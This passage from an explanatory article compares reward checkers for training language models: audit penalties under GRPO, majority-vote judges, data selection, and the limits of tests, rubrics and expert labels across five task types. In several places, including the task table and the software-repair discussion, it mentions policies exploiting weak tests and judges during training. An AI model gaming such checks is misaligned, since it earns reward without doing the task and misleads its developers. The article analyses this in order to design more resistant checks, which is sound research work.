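A penalty for failing the audit would reduce the number of audits needed. With a pass rate of 20% and audits of 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 7 points. But GRPO measures each score against the group, so a large penalty changes the advantages of the other attempts. In a group with two right attempts, five ordinary failures and one attempt scored at −7, each right attempt gets +0.66 instead of the +1.73 it would get if the penalized attempt scored 0. Each ordinary failure gets +0.26, so the update reinforces those failures.

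### More attempts or better checks

With a fixed budget, spending more on each check leaves less for attempts. One way to improve a check is to ask a judge three times and take the majority. If the judge's mistakes are random and it accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of correct ones, taking the majority lowers both error rates to 15.6% and raises Youden's index from 0.50 to 0.69.

At a pass rate of 50%, the number of attempts needed for an equally precise update is roughly proportional to 1/J². By that measure, taking three votes per attempt improves precision as much as running 1.9 times as many attempts. Voting is the less expensive option when a check costs less than about 80% of an attempt, so it looks like good value for long software tasks, where attempts are expensive.

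Real judges repeat many of their mistakes, so extra votes help less than they would if each vote's errors were independent. When the Qwen team's task screener went from three votes to five, which took two thirds more judge calls, it approved 85.1% of the tasks whose tests matched their instructions, up from 76.6%. But the share of its approvals that were correct didn't improve, going from 73.5% to 72.7%.

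The team also tested whether a model learns better by imitating fewer, checked examples than by imitating more, unchecked ones. Its evaluating agent selected about half of 19,050 programs. The base model scored 11.41.

| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Selected by the evaluating agent | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All of them | 19,050 | 24.75 |

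Training on the selected programs worked better than training on an equal number taken without selection, but training on the full set worked best. The team still had to generate and evaluate all 19,050 programs to make the selection, so it saved only training time, with 426 updates instead of 600. The scores were also unstable. With the full set, the model scored 23.14, 21.15 and 24.75 at successive checkpoints, so a 2-point difference between methods isn't strong evidence that one is better.

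A stricter selection standard also yields fewer but better programs. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader on a separate validation set, the 139 programs that scored at least 8 passed 61.5% of the hidden tests on average, while the 30 that scored at least 10 passed 72.1%.

Making a checker stricter can also reduce false approvals while increasing false rejections. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can separate sound research proposals from weak ones. Llama 3.3 70B at first approved nearly everything, correctly identifying 100% of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the weak ones. When the prompt told it to be more critical, it identified 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the weak ones. Youden's index, the sum of these two rates minus 1, rose from 0.05 to 0.30, so for this judge the improvement in catching weak proposals clearly outweighed the loss of some sound ones.

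### Five tasks compared

The property that first limits training varies by task. The table lists typical conditions, with the limit and a way to relax it in the last two rows.

| | Competition mathematics with an answer key | Formal proof | Software repair against tests | Research report graded by rubric | Choosing between research proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per check | negligible | low | low, after an expensive setup | one or more model calls per report | negligible with a key, but each label takes several experts |
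| Latency | moments | usually seconds | a minute or more | seconds to minutes | moments with a key, months for real outcomes |
| Reward density | good at middling pass rates | very low for hard theorems | moderate | high | one bit per pair at most |
| Noise | some right answers rejected, some wrong keys | almost none | unfair or inconsistent tests | substantial, and worse with a weak judge | high, since experts disagree |
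| Coverage | final answer only | everything in the formal statement | behavior on tested inputs | listed criteria, seldom the truth of the claims | experts' opinions, not results |
| Resistance to exploitation | high | high if people write the statements | moderate, with isolation and monitoring | low with a weak judge | high with a fixed key, low with a judge |
| **Binds first** | reward density | reward density | resistance to exploitation | coverage | noise |
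| **What would relax it** | harder problems with reliable keys | intermediate lemmas, easier theorems | isolation, monitoring | data and code the checker can rerun | running the experiments |

As a policy improves at competition mathematics, it starts to solve some problems every time, and those problems stop producing updates. Harder problems restore the signal, but fewer people can write reliable answer keys for them, so a denser signal may be more expensive and less accurate. For a weaker policy that still has plenty of suitable problems, wrong answer keys would matter sooner than a lack of harder problems.

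Formal proof checkers have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses from rubrics. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes proof assistants such as Lean as sound and deterministic verifiers, so noise and exploitation are minor problems. But a proof with one missing step fails just as a blank page does. Checking lemmas separately lets the policy earn reward before it can prove the whole theorem.

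Ding and colleagues also mention systems that propose their own conjectures and then try to prove them. These systems gain density because they can supply conjectures across an endless range of difficulty. But they lose some coverage of what mathematicians want, because a true and provable conjecture may interest no one.

Software repair is harder to classify because its tests fall short on several properties at once. They reject some good fixes and accept many that maintainers would turn down. In a long training run, exploitation probably matters most because it gets worse during training. In a short run on a weak policy, rejecting good fixes would probably do more damage.

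A research report can earn credit on every line of a rubric and still be wrong. *DeepResearch Arena* (2025), a benchmark with over 10,000 tasks drawn from academic seminars, grades reports on key points extracted for the task and on a checklist written for it, which gives a dense score. But if a report describes a new experiment, a judge who has only the text can't tell whether the experiment worked as described.

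A stronger judge would reduce noise and exploitation, but the checker would still need the materials behind the report, which are often missing. Of 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Rerunning experiments would also lengthen a check from a few minutes to hours or days. Checking one randomly chosen claim per report would take less time and keep much of the benefit.

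Research proposals are hard to label consistently. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by a model. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before any discussion. It rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team kept only judgments made with strong confidence, and to 77% when the team also kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

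Each step made the labels more reliable but reduced their number, leaving 92 pairs in the final benchmark. The benchmark also leaves out close calls, which are common in real funding decisions. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, plus or minus about 10 points. Almost all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

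Label noise explains only part of this. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, and the labels and the comparison researchers are right equally often, with independent errors. Agreement of 77% then means that each is right about 87% of the time. A model that matches such labels 60% of the time is right about 64% of the time, so its Youden's index as a checker is only 0.27. If researchers tend to make the same mistakes, their true accuracy could be much lower than 87%.

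A developer could instead run the proposed experiments and reward a model for choosing the proposal that turned out better. This would remove the disagreement between judges, but it would work only for research that produces results quickly, and much safety research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives AI agents a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and compares their proposals with a reference that already exists, the papers the field published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human researchers, mainly in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. A developer could build many such comparisons from past years without waiting for new papers, provided the model hadn't been exposed to the later ones. Used as a reward, though, the comparison would favor ideas the field was about to pursue anyway and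 give low scores to good ideas that everyone had overlooked.
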